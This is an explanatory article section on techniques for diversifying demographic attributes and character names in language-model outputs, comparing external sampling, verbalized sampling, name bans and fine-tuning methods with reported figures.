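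In 2023, Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues proposed having a model correct itself by criticizing the demographic mix of its answer, revising the answer and voting on the revisions. Their test requests asked for people in various professions, and *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) reused these requests to test whether prompting in several languages would diversify the people named. Self-criticism suits a request for a list of ten scientists, where the model can review the whole list, but a story with one scientist has no mix to criticize.

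### Drawing the attribute outside the model

Ordinary software can draw the attribute at random, which the model can't do, and write the result into the prompt. "Write a story about a nurse" then becomes, for example, "Write a story about a male nurse". Nizam and Davis's image system uses a version of this method, dividing pictures among more specific prompts.

A publisher of English reading exercises, for example, might choose eight countries and give each a weight. Each country gets an interval between 0 and 1 whose width matches its weight. For every story, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the country whose interval contains it. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 draws, with a 95% margin for chance.

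| Country | Weight | Interval | Expected stories | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 30% | 0.00–0.30 | 300 | ±28 |
| United States | 20% | 0.30–0.50 | 200 | ±25 |
| Nigeria | 15% | 0.50–0.65 | 150 | ±22 |
| Philippines | 10% | 0.65–0.75 | 100 | ±19 |
| United Kingdom | 10% | 0.75–0.85 | 100 | ±19 |
| Kenya | 8% | 0.85–0.93 | 80 | ±17 |
| Canada | 5% | 0.93–0.98 | 50 | ±14 |
| Jamaica | 2% | 0.98–1.00 | 20 | ±9 |

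If the publisher generates all 1,000 stories in one batch, it can get the exact counts by shuffling a list that contains India 300 times, the United States 200 times, and so on. A service that answers requests as they arrive can use the random draw, and its shares will approach the weights as requests accumulate.

These are counts of instructions, so someone still has to check that the stories follow them. The software also has to detect when the prompt leaves the attribute open. A story about Kenyan independence can't be set in Canada. Google's image generator failed at this in 2024, when it added variety where the request ruled it out.

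A harder problem is that naming an attribute can change the portrayal. A model told to write a Norwegian story tends to write about fjords and spirits, so the stories may be clichéd even if the mix of countries is perfect. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had models describe themselves as members of various demographic groups. The descriptions for non-binary people were markedly less varied than those for most other groups and contained more words that set the group apart. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, a model told to answer survey questions as a woman gave the same answer every time to nine questions, while a version fine-tuned to represent women did so for none. Mentioning the attribute only in passing, as in "a dentist in Oslo", may reduce the problem.

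### Verbalized sampling

A developer who doesn't want to choose the categories can ask the model for several answers at once, each with a probability, and have software pick one at random using those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues call this verbalized sampling. In their standard prompt they ask for five responses, and in a variant they ask only for responses with a probability below 10%, which pushes the model toward rarer ideas.

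In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made the texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, measured by how much they differed in meaning. After preference training, poems by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter open model, kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity with ordinary prompting and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. Larger models gained more diversity and lost less quality than smaller ones.

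The stated probabilities may contribute little to the effect of verbalized sampling. When human raters scored the variety of jokes on a four-point scale, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes 2.93, and verbalized sampling 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared lists with and without probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain list covered 92.8% of the possibilities and the list with probabilities 87.2%. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. The gain for stories and poems was larger than for jokes, so the probabilities may help more with longer texts.

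The method may also have the wrong target. Zhang and colleagues wanted to recover the distribution a model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the result closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. For occupations, a close match with web text could mean mostly male engineers, since the first OLMo's training data leaned male for most jobs. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the texts were but didn't count the characters' genders.

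A model can still describe a distribution more accurately than it reproduces one through separate answers. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for the distribution of Americans' answers to 100 survey questions, its average distance from the real results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 individuals. It also reproduced artificial targets to within 0.05, but the prompt had stated those targets, so the model mostly had to repeat them. A developer who can check the model's estimates can therefore use them as the shares and make the random draw in software.

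### Does a new default replace the old one?

Banning a default can produce a new one, though it seems simpler than the other methods. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. With only two categories, a ban reverses the skew, since a model told not to write female nurses will write male ones.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this for names such as Elara and Elias. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models under eight strategies. Their measure is the probability that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories share a name. If name i appears cᵢ times among N characters, then

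collision probability = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

They split the total into names given to at least 2% of a model's characters before any remedy, and all other names. The table averages 19 models and leaves out one that rarely names characters. The last column includes that model and shows the share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in US records.

| Strategy | Collision probability | From old defaults | From other names | Real first names |
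|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.3% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban the model's 20 commonest names | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Second model reviews names against a running count | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Candidate names with strict tracking | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban created new defaults. Gemma 3 27B switched to "Hemlock", and a version of Gemma already fine-tuned to avoid overused names switched to "Fitzwilliam". But total concentration fell by more than three quarters, and only about a sixth of what the ban removed came back under new names, so the figures don't support Mozo Quesada and colleagues' conclusion that bans merely displace the concentration. A stronger objection to the ban is that the new names were often invented. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the ban backfired. It seldom named its characters until it received a list of forbidden names, then called 78 of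 them Zorvath, and its collision probability rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect on the 20 models.

The strategy in the last row has the model write the story with blanks for the names, then propose five sets of names with probabilities. Software picks a set and rejects names that have been too common, either in the model's earlier stories or in the current run. The collision probability was already down to 0.8% without this tracking, so the blanks and candidate lists account for most of the reduction. But without tracking, a weaker default name can last indefinitely. Elara remained the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, at 9% to 12% of characters. With tracking, Elara disappeared and Kaelen became the most common, at 4% to 6%.

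Tracking uses about 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary story, and part of its advantage depends on how names are counted. The 0.4% figure is based on full names, so Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne count as different names. If only first names are counted, the figure is 1.0%, compared with 1.1% for the reviewer. Three readers who didn't know which method had produced each story preferred the tracked names in six of the eight comparisons with ordinary stories that had a clear winner, but eight comparisons are too few to settle whether readers notice.

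### Fine-tuning toward a chosen share

Fine-tuning is the most expensive remedy because it requires access to the model's weights, a training set and a new round of training for each model. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), by Khalifa and colleagues, was an early attempt to train a model toward a stated share. They started with a GPT-2 that had learned from Wikipedia biographies and wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. Their target distribution p reweights the original distribution a:

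p(x) ∝ a(x) × exp(λ × φ(x))

Here φ(x) is 1 if biography x is about a woman and 0 otherwise. Raising women's share from 7.4% to 50% multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by 12.5, so λ is ln 12.5, or about 2.5. The formula doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two biographies of women, or of any two biographies of men, so it preserves the variety within each group. Training brought the model only part of the way to p, with women's share reaching about 36%. When Khalifa and colleagues also required every biography to be about a scientist, 75% were, and women's share was 29%.

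Jiang and colleagues move the random draw inside the model. They add a steering token for each category, such as one for men and one for women. The model first samples a steering token from its own probabilities, then writes the answer after it. Training minimizes the sum of two losses. One is KL(target ‖ model) over the steering tokens alone. If the target is 21% women among software developers and the model gives the token for women a probability of 8%, this loss is 0.79 × ln(0.79/0.92) + 0.21 × ln(0.21/0.08), or about 0.08. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the target.

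The other loss is meant to make the text agree with the token. It comes from Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which raises the probability of accepted examples and lowers that of rejected ones, treating each example separately. Each accepted example is a steering token followed by a matching answer, and the accepted examples appear in the target proportions. In a rejected example, the answer follows the token for a different category.

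They trained two Qwen 2.5 and two Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 25 British and 14 American occupations. For gender, they used two targets, labor statistics and an even split. For race (five categories) and mood (positive, negative or neutral), they used only an even split. The published scores are average errors per category, so they can't be compared between attributes with different numbers of categories. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores converted to total variation, the percentage of answers that would have to change to match the target.

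| Attribute and target | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, UK workforce | 13 | 14 | 19 | 9 |
| Gender, UK even split | 31 | 8 | 50 | 5 |
| Gender, US workforce | 13 | 25 | 18 | 9 |
| Gender, US even split | 31 | 5 | 50 | 6 |
| Race, even split | 80 | 31 | 66 | 28 |
| Mood, even split | 61 | 24 | 55 | 17 |

Steering tokens did best on five of the six targets, although more than a quarter of the answers about race were still in the wrong category. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the right proportions came close when the target was an even split. In all four models, direct preference optimization gave every worker in an occupation the same gender when the target was 50/50. Jang and colleagues point out that rewarding single answers makes it optimal to repeat the best one. They suggest scoring groups of answers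 instead, but haven't tested this.

All these results come from direct questions such as "What is the gender of the nurse?" When Jiang and colleagues asked for short stories about a worker's day, training barely changed the gender balance. Women's share had been 32 to 38 percentage points away from the target of an even split, and training reduced that error by no more than one point in any of the four models. Training did improve the mix of moods in the stories, lowering the share that would have to change to match the target from 45–63% to 20–48%.

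They suggest that in a longer text the model's old associations between gender and occupation override the token. But models rarely ignore a gender stated in words in the prompt, as Gadhia and colleagues' stories showed. So sampling the gender at random outside the model and writing "a male nurse" in the prompt would probably have changed the stories far more than the training did, and for much less money.

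For direct questions, the training carried over to paraphrases the models had not seen. In a stricter test, models trained on British occupations answered questions about American ones, most of which were new to them. Women's share in their answers was 8 to 10 points away from the workforce target and 5 to 13 points away from the even split. The two Llama models did better on the even split with ordinary fine-tuning. Other abilities changed little, although the larger Qwen model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 67.6% to 65.2%.

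### Training a model to ignore the user's location

Col and Chan tried fine-tuning for a different purpose, to stop models from mentioning the user's country when it was irrelevant. They paired each of 193 countries with the same neutral responses to teach the models that location made no difference. The rate of mentions went from 13.74% to 13.56% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 12.80% to 12.88% for Qwen3-8B. Neither change was statistically significant.

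They conclude that pretraining has built the bias into the models too deeply for light fine-tuning to remove. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they tried only one training setup and did not test the base models. They also don't report whether the fine-tuned models learned to give the neutral responses. If they didn't, the training failed for a more ordinary reason. Jiang and colleagues used the same technique, which trains a small set of added weights, and changed their models' answers a great deal.

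An easier option for developers is to leave the user's location out of the prompt unless the request needs it, since the models almost never mentioned the user's country when the location wasn't given.

### Matching one attribute and missing the combinations

A model can meet a target for gender and another for race and still leave out a group defined by both. Suppose the targets for 1,000 fictional engineers are 50% women and 12% Black people. These engineers meet both:

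| | Black | Not Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Men | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

A set of generated descriptions could include 120 Black men and no Black women. The same gender and race totals could also come from a set with 120 Black women and no Black men, so checking gender and race separately can't distinguish the two cases. Fine-tuning on one attribute at a time has the same limitation, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that combined attributes need further work.

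With external sampling, drawing gender and race separately gives 60 Black women per 1,000 people on average, since 50% of 12% is 6%. That is right if gender and race are unrelated in the target distribution, as they nearly are in the general population. If the target is the current workforce, the developer has to draw gender and race together, using a table of the actual share of engineers in each combination, such as Black women.

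Such tables grow quickly. Two genders, eight racial categories, seven religions and four sexual orientations make 448 combinations, so 1,000 stories would average just over two per combination. With that many stories, an auditor can check a few combinations chosen in advance but can't estimate them all.
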